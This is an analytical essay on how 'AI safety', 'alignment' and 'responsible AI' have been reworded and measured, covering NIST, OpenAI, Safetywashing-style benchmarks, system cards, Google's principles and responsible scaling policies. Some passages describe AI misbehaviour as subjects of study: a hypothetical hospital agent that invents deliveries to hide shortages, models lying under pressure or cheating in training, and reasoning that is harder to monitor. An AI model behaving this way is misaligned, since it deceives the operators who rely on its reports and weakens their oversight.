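NIST also ran the AI Safety Institute Consortium, through which more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations worked on guidelines and standards for measuring AI. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, "to reflect the group's newly expanded goals". The new goals included speeding up AI adoption and promoting American AI technology.

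NIST also changed how it described the consortium's past. On its original web page, it said that the members' work would lay the foundation for "AI safety across the world". In the 2026 announcement, it said the same work had been laying a foundation for "global AI metrology" (metrology is the science of measurement). Someone who read only the newer text could conclude that safety had been in the consortium's old name but had never been its aim.

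The new consortium has six task groups. One deals with chemical and biological security, and another will develop tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts. A third, the Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations group, works with IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence. Its stated goal is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. NIST's summary of the group's work lists misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, but doesn't mention discrimination, the harm that most people associate with "bias".

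NIST told members in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that "much" of the earlier work would continue. It expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026 and described the chemical and biological group as restarting. So at least some of the work had lapsed before NIST revived it under the new name.

Consortium members have little freedom to tell outsiders what has changed. Their amended agreement limits their public statements about the consortium to a text supplied by NIST. That text mentions "innovative and secure" AI but not safe AI. Members may share NIST's announcements, but they must send the agency any opinion article for clearance.

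### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

In autumn 2026 American agencies began to replace the term "artificial intelligence" itself. President Trump had signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), on 29 September. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The stated reason is that today's systems go well beyond what people imagined when they coined the older term.

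Agencies have complied unevenly. NIST's general page on AI, created in 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). NASA has added a notice about the order to an explainer by Friesen (2024), which is now titled *What is Super Intelligence?*. NIST asks for expertise in "Super Intelligence Governance" on its application page for the consortium, but the page's title still refers to the "NIST AI Consortium".

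The order changes the term but not what it covers. Giella reports that it defines "Super Intelligence" as anything that counts as "artificial intelligence" under an existing federal statute: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. Among AI researchers, "superintelligence" means an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, and people who worry about extinction have used the word for the systems they fear most. Official usage now extends it to nearly all AI, including programs that suggest films.

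This could cause trouble for legislators. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence, which as the executive branch uses the term would also cover software that suggests films. Congress can avoid this by writing its own definition, and Representative Ted Lieu has said that it will reserve "SI" for models at or near the older, higher standard. California's governor told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's order also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

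### OpenAI's mission statement

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and tax-exempt organisations in the United States must describe their mission in an annual return. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2024, gave the mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI added that it aimed to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" and to spread the benefits widely and evenly.

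OpenAI's return for 2024, signed a year later, gives the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The words "safely", "safe" and "responsibly" no longer appear. The press paid less attention to two other omissions, the freedom from a need for financial return and the even distribution of benefits.

OpenAI's mission statement referred to safety in its returns for eight years, and the return for 2024 was the first without such a reference. According to the wordings reproduced in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), every return from 2016 onward had mentioned "safe AI technology", but "safely" appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023. Gioino is therefore mistaken in writing that "safely" had been in every earlier filing.

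Gioino quotes OpenAI's statement that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal" as the company's explanation, but the statement seems to concern an earlier change and does not explain why OpenAI changed the tax form when it did. OpenAI had used the sentence about benefiting all of humanity in its public charter since 2018, followed by a commitment to try to build safe AI. The new return brought the tax filing into line with the charter's opening sentence but left out the rest.

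The 2024 return is poor evidence that OpenAI had stopped doing safety work, because OpenAI wrote a good deal about safety elsewhere in it. It reported grants for AI safety and alignment research, and described the Safety and Security Committee it had formed in May 2024 to oversee the development and release of models. It explained the committee's purpose by referring to AI that "safely benefits humanity", the phrase it had just removed from the mission.

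The stronger criticism came from Alnoor Ebrahim, the nonprofit scholar who first noticed the change. He argued that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission didn't explicitly mention it. OpenAI itself gives the mission weight by describing its related organisations, in both returns, as "legally bound" to pursue it. The word "safely" was too vague to define in advance what would count as a breach, but state attorneys general supervise charities and could have given it some force.

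Those supervisors, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, did obtain a more definite commitment when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. OpenAI agreed that on questions of safety and security, directors of the new for-profit company would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This answers part of Ebrahim's concern. But the mission statement no longer mentions safety, so the attorneys general would have to argue that an unsafe system fails to benefit humanity.

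### Vague enough to drop, or replaced by something clearer

Officials may have dropped "safety" from these names because the word had come to cover so much that its opponents could attack it at its weakest point. The British case gives this some support, since the government disowned work on bias and free speech as it dropped the word. The American complaint about censorship is similar, and both cases fit Albergotti's warning that a broad label would draw work on biological weapons into partisan fights.

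However, none of these officials gave vagueness as the reason for removing the word. New governments had taken office in both countries and wanted AI investment, which would be reason enough. The president also replaced "artificial intelligence" even though Congress had defined it in a statute, which suggests that a firmer definition would not have saved "safety". The statute did protect the term's meaning, because an executive order cannot amend a statute. A legal definition of AI safety might likewise have preserved the institutes' duties but not their names.

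The opposite view, that the new names are narrower and clearer and the core work went on, fits the British institute best. "Security" describes tests for weapons and cyberattacks more clearly to the public than "safety" did, even if it covers accidents less well. The American names are not narrower, since "Standards and Innovation" could cover nearly anything a technology agency does and "AI Consortium" names a subject but no purpose. The American documents still include testing for chemical and biological risks, but the centre no longer publishes its findings and consortium members are confined to an approved text, so outsiders must rely largely on the government's word for how much testing is being done.

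## "Alignment" in research, products and benchmarks

"Alignment" began as the name for the research problem of making sure that a machine far more intelligent than people has goals that people can accept. It is now also a selling point. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a new model, describes the model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

### From superintelligence to chatbots

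The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, used to call this problem "Friendly AI". The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it "the control problem". In 2014 MIRI and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, both wanted a different name and began to write about "alignment". MIRI's staff remember Russell suggesting the word, though Russell has said he didn't coin it.

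MIRI's staff wanted a more neutral term than "Friendly AI", which made it sound as if the only difficulty was giving a machine good values. They wanted the new term to cover the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and steerable. Russell mostly used the term "value alignment", by which he meant matching a machine's objectives to human preferences. MIRI and Russell noticed only later that they meant different things, so "alignment" has never had a single baseline meaning.

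Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a narrower definition in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He called an AI system aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An AI assistant that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges, is still aligned by this definition, which concerns the assistant's motives and not its knowledge or skill. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this property "intent alignment".

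Christiano deliberately left out the problem of working out what is right, and mistakes that come from ignorance. He thought those problems less urgent and expected them to need different techniques. He admitted that his definition was "extremely imprecise", since it is unclear what it means for a machine to try, or even for a person to want something. A system's training objective doesn't settle what the system is trying to do. He pointed out that evolution selected people for having descendants without making that each person's motive.

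Most AI researchers ignored or dismissed the problem until language models made it practical, David Krueger writes in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, only to predict the next word of internet text, so it didn't follow instructions. To get the French for "apple", a user could type a list of fruits with their French names and leave the last one blank, and GPT-3 would probably fill in "pomme". GPT-3 could already translate, and further training, which researchers called alignment, got it to do so when a user simply asked.

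In a common form of this training, people compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Someone who asks how to fill in a tax form will prefer a polite answer to an insulting one and a correct answer to a wrong one. The same comparisons therefore make the model both better behaved and more useful, and the developer calls both results "alignment".

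According to Krueger, researchers came to use "alignment" to mean getting a language model to do what people want, whereas it had meant getting the model to *want* to do it. A model that mistranslates because it knows little French is misaligned in the newer sense but not in Christiano's older one. Researchers had a practical reason for the change, and no company's lawyers planned it, but companies gained because they could now count product improvements as progress on a safety problem.

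### Five confusions, and which way they mislead

Krueger lists five confusions about "alignment" and says they all make the situation look better than it is. One way to test this claim is to ask whether any of them could also make someone too pessimistic.

People often confuse a system's alignment with the evidence for it, which Krueger calls assurance. Developers shape a language model's behaviour by trial and error, much as people train a dog with treats, rather than writing its goals line by line, so a model that behaves well may not have the goals they wanted. Krueger says that when a company calls a model aligned, it means that its own staff think the model is aligned. Confusing alignment with evidence of it usually favours the company, but a critic could make the same mistake by treating a lack of proof that a model is aligned as proof that it has bad goals.

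Krueger also objects to calling models "aligned" without qualification, because every model misbehaves sometimes and nobody knows how much misbehaviour is tolerable. The word can hide the remaining failures, but "unaligned" can mislead just as badly, by making a model that deceives one user in a million sound like one that deceives everybody.

The gap between intentions and values matters more as AI systems act with less supervision. A translation app only has to translate what it is given, but an agent that guesses what its owner would want next, and does it, needs a good grasp of the owner's values. An owner who has handed over enough control may not be able to take it back. Krueger says that researchers who call a model "pretty aligned" often mean only that it follows instructions. Someone who takes "aligned" to cover values might call the translation app misaligned for faithfully translating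 a cruel letter. Krueger's description of intent alignment as "the AI behaves as intended" is inaccurate, because Christiano's assistant was aligned even though it bought apples for someone who wanted oranges.

Talk of alignment also tends to suggest that today's methods will work on much more capable systems. Krueger doubts this because such systems may be able to fool their testers, and because companies plan to have AI build its own successors, which could work quite differently. But extrapolating from present systems can also make people too pessimistic. Larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, but Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *The MASK Benchmark* that still larger models reversed the trend.

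Krueger argues that solving alignment would not be enough to avoid catastrophe, because somebody still has to choose whose intentions or values the systems serve. A small group could use obedient AI to seize power, or AI could serve companies that care about profit and not people. Researchers may nevertheless speak as if solving alignment would be enough. The opposite error is to assume that catastrophe must follow if alignment remains unsolved. Christiano's definition of alignment excludes precautions such as keeping an AI system in a secure box, and these might prevent harm from a system with bad goals.

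All five confusions can therefore mislead in either direction, so Krueger's claim is too strong if it is about the confusions themselves. It is more convincing if it is about who is speaking, because most public claims that a particular model is aligned come from the company selling it, which has a commercial reason not to correct a generous reading. Krueger doesn't count how often each reading occurs, so his claim rests on his experience of the field.

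### A requirement or a safety property

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which the security company Trail of Bits first published in 2023, Heidy Khlaaf argues that alignment belongs to the wrong category, even when everybody understands the term. Engineers use "system requirement" for a statement of what a system should do to satisfy its makers or users. Khlaaf classes value alignment as a system requirement because "the system should act in accordance with human values" is such a statement.

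A system can meet such a requirement and still hurt people, like Khlaaf's example of a self-driving car that cuts in to reach the correct lane. She concludes that alignment is not enough for safety and shouldn't count as part of it. Developers who write harmlessness into a model's intended values still need a separate risk assessment.

Some people who work closely with the technical idea of alignment accept half of this. In *AI alignment*, Matuschak (2023) defines the problem as building a system that does what its operator would intend, and adds that an aligned AI "still poses terrible risk". A model that helps a malicious chemist make a nerve agent, for example, is doing what its user wants.

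One reply to the other half of the claim, that alignment is no part of safety, uses Christiano's definition. In AXRP's interview, he described misalignment as an AI system working at cross purposes to humanity. Suppose, for example, that a hospital uses an AI agent to order drugs, and the agent learns that it scores well when its records look complete. It meets every requirement its testers check, but hides shortages by inventing deliveries. Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition that can result in a system producing harm, and an agent that works against its operators fits that definition. Reducing the chance of such an agent is therefore safety work by the engineers' own standard.

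Khlaaf could answer that her account already covers failures that arise while a system is trying to meet its makers' intent. But the agent is hardly trying to meet that intent, and testing it against its requirements could miss the problem. Her argument works best against the broad definition she quotes, which requires designers to be able to *assure* that a system's goals and behaviour match human values. That definition builds assurance into alignment, which is the first confusion Krueger identifies. She shows only that intent alignment is insufficient. A hospital would need to know both that the agent isn't deceiving it and that an honest agent following the rules won't poison anybody.

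### Measuring whether a safety score is really a capability score

If training for alignment also makes a model more useful, an outsider needs a way to tell the two effects apart. *Safetywashing*, by Richard Ren and colleagues, offered one in 2024. The models they tested, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now far behind the best ones, so the results are out of date, but the method still works.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 language models trained to chat on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. This sum, the first principal component, accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the models, and the researchers used it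 as each model's capability score.

For each safety benchmark, they then calculated Spearman's correlation between the models' capability and safety rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the two rankings are identical, and minus 100 per cent means that one reverses the other. They repeated the calculation using the amount of computation used to train each model instead of its capability score.

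A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Five models take two capability tests and two safety tests:

| Model | Science | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 30 | 10 | −2.06 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 40 | −0.50 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 30 | −0.35 | 42 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 0.85 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 2.06 | 66 | 55 |

Model D is 0.707 standard deviations above average in science and 0.500 above average in maths. When there are only two tests and their scores rise together, the first principal component gives each a weight of 0.707, so D's capability score is 0.707 × (0.707 + 0.500), or 0.85.

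Spearman's formula is 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. On truthfulness, only B and C swap places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 per cent. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, the squared differences add up to 26 and the correlation is −30 per cent. A company could have raised its truthfulness score just by building a more capable model, but that wouldn't reliably have improved its jailbreak score.

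The real results varied a great deal. In these figures a higher score always means safer behaviour:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
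| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

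The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capabilities at that level provides little information that a capability benchmark doesn't. The paper used MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as its two tests of alignment. Some of the best base models, which had not had the extra training for chat, beat many chat models on MT-Bench, so "alignment" was a poor description of what that test measured.

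The choice of formula can produce the same effect. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of it is the Brier score, on which lower is better. This score adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Suppose one model is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time, and another is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the other, so the more accurate model seems better calibrated. On a large test of general knowledge, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had 20.1 per cent.

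A high correlation shows that, among the models tested, the more capable ones usually got better safety scores. The property the benchmark measures may still be important. If more capable models really repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better off, but it is wrong to present the improvement as the result of safety work.

A correlation with capability doesn't show that capability caused the better score, either. A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum summary of the paper by its authors, pointed out that newer models tend to have had more safety training as well as more capability. Safety training alone might therefore explain the better scores. The reader added that researchers could lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by testing more models with special safety training. One author agreed that the figures depend on the choice of models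 and don't establish a cause, but defended them as a practical first guide to which problems will remain as models grow.

A low correlation proves even less, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The strongly negative correlation for weapons knowledge follows almost by definition, because the test gives lower scores to models with more of that knowledge.

### What later benchmarks added

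*Safetywashing* recommended building tests that separate a safety property from capability, and Ren and several of his co-authors built one for honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. Truthfulness tests mostly check whether a model's answers are correct, so Ren and colleagues instead compared what a model asserts with what it appears to believe. They first gave it a prompt that creates pressure to lie, such as a request for a misleading press statement. Then they asked it about the same fact three times neutrally. If the neutral answers were consistent and contradicted its assertion under pressure, they counted that assertion as a lie.

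Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest (correlations of 87.3 and −59.9 per cent). A company that used accuracy scores to claim progress on honesty would have had the direction wrong. The honesty score also has a weakness, because Ren and colleagues don't count evasive answers as lies. A model that dodged every awkward question would get a perfect score.

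*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' inclination towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability using ratings from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which *Safetywashing* had used as a test of alignment. Both uses are defensible, because people vote for answers that are competent as well as agreeable.

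Two other studies show how easily these correlations change. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and at first found that models with better general knowledge in a language resisted attacks better in it, with a correlation of −0.47 between knowledge and successful attacks. The correlation shrank to −0.03 once the researchers removed the average differences between models and between languages. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied benchmarks for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

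Wang and colleagues also found that a useless model could outscore some real ones on R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to read records of what agents did and decide which were unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record, and 52.7 per cent of its answers are correct because 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

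On another of their benchmarks, AgentHarm, the safety score is one minus the share of a harmful task that the agent completes. The score doesn't record whether the agent refused, so an agent can also score well by being incompetent. Among the 18 models they compared on three tests, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score, and it is a small model that was almost the weakest of them at science questions.

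Sometimes a safety score measures a company's filters instead of its model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) recorded perfect safety scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then traced them to the companies' filters, which had blocked the prompts before they reached the models. The filters do protect customers who use the filtered service, but the scores are no evidence of how the models would behave without the filters.

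To address problems of this kind, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, ask evaluators to report a model's capability, its behaviour under attack and its developer's openness separately, not as a single safety score. *Safety Washing*, a framework presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes an audit rubric, the Safety Washing Index, based on five mechanisms that make models look safer than they are. The paper says it introduces the term "safety washing", but its meaning is at least the third the term has had. Scholl used it in 2022 for overstating how much one's work helps alignment, and Ren and colleagues used it for misrepresenting capability gains as safety gains. The 2026 framework uses it for any systematic overestimate of safety by the usual evaluation methods, intentional or not, so the critics' own term has begun to broaden to include honest mistakes.

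### Alignment claims in system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues criticised the evidence that Google DeepMind and others had offered as proof of safety. Google DeepMind had reported results on BBQ Disambiguated, the part of a bias benchmark in which the text of each question contains the answer. The benchmark's makers had included that part only for comparison with the ambiguous questions, where stereotypes are more likely to show. Scores on BBQ Disambiguated had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability.

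Recent claims about alignment are based on tests of behaviour. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a long alignment assessment in the system card. *Section 4a*, an online summary of that assessment, quotes the company calling the model its best-aligned yet "by a significant margin". The evidence included trial use, attempts by the model to cheat during training, an automated audit of its behaviour, and tests by outsiders.

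In the same passage, Anthropic said that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Both statements can be true, because if a model misbehaves a third as often as the one before it but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage more than triples. "Best-aligned" compares how often Anthropic's models misbehave, which is only part of what a buyer or a regulator needs to know.

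Anthropic reported that its own automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Claude Mythos 5, released in June, similar to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. It inferred that Claude Fable 5 would be about as well aligned, since it is the same underlying model. In the system card, Anthropic also cited a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, on which Mythos 5 had the best result so far. That benchmark tests resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, so it does not measure how the model behaves when no one is attacking it.

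The next release gives some evidence that developers' language does not always err towards optimism. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. The card's summary also mentions agreement from METR, an outside evaluator, but on how much the model could speed up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card that followed in November, likewise describes METR's report as one on capabilities. Alignment risk appears there as a change from the previous assessment, so readers need the older document to judge the new one.

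OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the section on alignment on 9 September. The revision made clear which tests OpenAI had built only after training the model, which matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere. OpenAI also added that not having observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The launch announcement calls the model the world's most aligned without any such qualification.

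OpenAI's other findings make the claim harder to check. In its safety overview, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because its written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. According to Transformer, a news site about AI, OpenAI regards the model's underlying alignment as the "main lever" for avoiding harm and monitoring as extra protection. But developers also use monitoring to check whether a model is aligned. If monitoring gets weaker, the company relies more on the model's alignment but has less evidence for it. This is an example of Krueger's assurance problem in a commercial product.

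The comparison behind the claim is also narrower than the claim itself. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in OpenAI's own evaluations, the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions and stay within the limits of its task. That supports calling it OpenAI's most aligned model, at least on those tests. To support calling it the most aligned in the world, OpenAI would have to run the same tests on other companies' models and publish the results.

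## "Responsible AI" and responsible scaling policies

"Safety" and "alignment" are supposed to be properties of an AI system, while "responsible AI" describes the conduct of the people who build and use it. Companies also use the phrase for the programmes that apply their rules. A typical programme starts with published principles. A review board of employees checks sensitive products against the principles, and engineers get toolkits, such as software that compares a model's error rates across groups of people. Some companies publish an annual report on this work. However, a company can still call its AI responsible if it has only the principles.

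"Responsible AI" describes conduct, so it shifts attention from the technology to its users and uses. A developer can promise responsible AI by writing rules for its customers, but promising safe AI implies something about the model itself.

### Laptops and aeroplanes

The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng thinks attention should go to how AI is used. In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025), written during the Paris summit, he argued that AI is a general-purpose technology that is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody applies it. He compared "AI safety" to "laptop safety", a notion he called obviously flawed, since a laptop does harm only through what people do with it. By contrast, a badly built aeroplane may crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot.

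Ng wants to stamp out harmful applications such as nonconsensual deepfake pornography, misinformation, unsafe medical diagnoses and addictive products. He also thinks the word "safety" has done damage. He blamed the Bletchley Park summit for slowing European AI development by spending time on "science-fiction" fears, though he gave no evidence of a slowdown.

Safety engineers would partly agree, since they also hold that a safety claim means little without a context of use. But some AI systems fail Ng's aeroplane test. The hospital agent that hides drug shortages, for example, is faulty because of how the developer built it, however carefully the hospital uses it. Ng assigns duties to people who build and use applications, which leaves the developer of the underlying model with little responsibility.

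The phrase "responsible AI" also doesn't specify what harm a company must prevent, what it must do or whom it must answer to. Ng's list of bad applications identifies some harms, but a company can adopt the phrase without adopting the list. Somebody injured by a product that its maker called safe can at least point to the injury. If the maker promised only to be responsible, the injured person must also show that the maker behaved badly, which may be difficult if it followed all of its own procedures.

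### Ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when an organisation publishes ethical commitments to look trustworthy or head off regulation, without changing what it does. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger used the phrase in 2019 about the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which he had helped write. He had wanted the guidelines to set "red lines" around uses such as lethal autonomous weapons, and complained that the final text listed these uses only as concerns.

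Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, treats an AI ethics pledge with "no policy, board, or audits" behind it as a simple sign of AI washing. The paper is conceptual and doesn't estimate how many companies fit this description. The sign also misses companies whose review boards have no power to stop a product.

There is little evidence on whether published principles change practice, and most of it is discouraging. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short ethical scenarios. Telling some participants to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional society for computing, had no observed effect on their choices compared with a control group. The experiment tested a reminder, though, and a code might work better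 if managers enforced it.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) draws on interviews with employees whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. These employees struggled to get attention when a product launch was near, and their work was hard to express in the metrics that companies reward. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from colleagues they relied on. The study found that companies' policies, practices and outcomes did not match. Interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest why sincere principles might have little effect.

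### Google's AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, an American military programme that used AI to identify targets. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the privacy group EPIC, notes that Google did not renew its Maven contract. Google told its staff about that decision a few days before it published the principles, so it is more likely that the protest led to both than that the principles changed Google's practice.

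The 2018 text listed AI applications that Google would not pursue, which the digital rights group EFF summarises as weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. The revised principles have a section on "responsible development and deployment", in which Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as quoted in Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025).

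Suppose Google agreed to build software to choose targets for an armed drone. The contract would have broken the 2018 weapons clause, which ruled out technology whose principal purpose was to injure people or directly help others do so, and anyone who read the contract could have seen that. Under the 2025 text, Google could sign the same contract as long as it provided "appropriate" oversight and due diligence. Google would decide how much was appropriate, so it would clearly break the new promise only if it provided none.

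The other exclusions were less exact. The surveillance clause applied only to systems that violated "internationally accepted norms", which governments dispute. A system for tracking members of a persecuted minority would probably have breached it, but a network of cameras in a city centre might not have. The clause on overall harm let Google go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, so an outsider could hardly have proved a breach. The 2018 text also ruled out any technology whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. The 2025 text still mentions both, but now as something Google's oversight should align with.

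Even the weapons clause had gaps. Google could still work for armed forces on communications, logistics and medicine, and the clause did not clearly cover ordinary cloud computing sold to an army, which has no single principal purpose. It was still the clearest of the four promises, and Google did not replace it with anything as definite.

*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that a spokesperson, when asked about the change, pointed to a blog post in which Google said democracies should lead in AI development. That is a serious reason to drop a ban on weapons, since someone who thinks democratic countries need good military AI may consider it responsible to supply it. But it doesn't explain why Google also dropped its promise about surveillance that violates international norms.

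The blog post was about "responsible AI", but Bicheno (2025) points out in *If you don't like Google's AI principles, well, it has others* that it did not highlight the removal. *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* reports that Google released its latest Responsible AI Progress Report at the same time. The company kept using the word "responsible" while withdrawing the promises that had given the word most of its definite meaning.

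### Can scaling be responsible?

In AI, "scaling" means making models more capable, usually by training them with more computing power. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer state what level of capability it could handle safely with its existing protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. METR expected such voluntary commitments to reduce risk but not to be sufficient. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023.

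Within weeks of the term's appearance, Campos (2023) objected in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* that the name "responsible scaling" treated further scaling as a given before anyone had run the safety tests. He wrote that "catastrophic scaling" might be a better name if nobody could rule out a 1 per cent risk of extinction. He suggested renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

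Campos's larger complaint was that the policies set no acceptable probability for any harm. Anthropic had written that models at its next danger level were "unlikely" to be able to survive on their own in the outside world. Campos replied that it matters a great deal whether "unlikely" means one chance in 10 or one in 1,000. Without a number, Campos argued, nobody can tell afterwards whether a company managed the risk badly or was unlucky.

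Oliver Habryka and Ryan Greenblatt, who both work on AI risk, discussed the name "responsible scaling policy" in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023). Habryka worried that people were redefining terms, as he thought had happened to "alignment". He preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments", in which a company would say when it would stop and when it would resume. Greenblatt agreed that this was a better term, although it left out the protective measures that might make a pause unnecessary. He cared less about names and thought the main benefit was a written policy that outsiders could criticise and employees could cite when they objected to a decision.

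Other defenders also wrote more about the policies than about the name. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that campaigners for a pause in AI development lacked a coherent proposal and that good scaling policies were a necessary first step. Paul Christiano, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), said that the policies made a pause more likely if protections weren't ready in time, but could not replace regulation. These are good answers to the charge that the policies were useless, but not to Campos's charge that the name would lead policymakers to think the risk was under control.

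The defence also relied heavily on the possibility of a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy.

### Anthropic's promises in 2023 and 2026

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic promised to strengthen its security before training such a model and its safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

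Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. The table compares version 1.0 with version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | "We commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever safety procedures fall behind | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, or if every rival with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic has yet to match them; otherwise it "would strongly consider pausing" |
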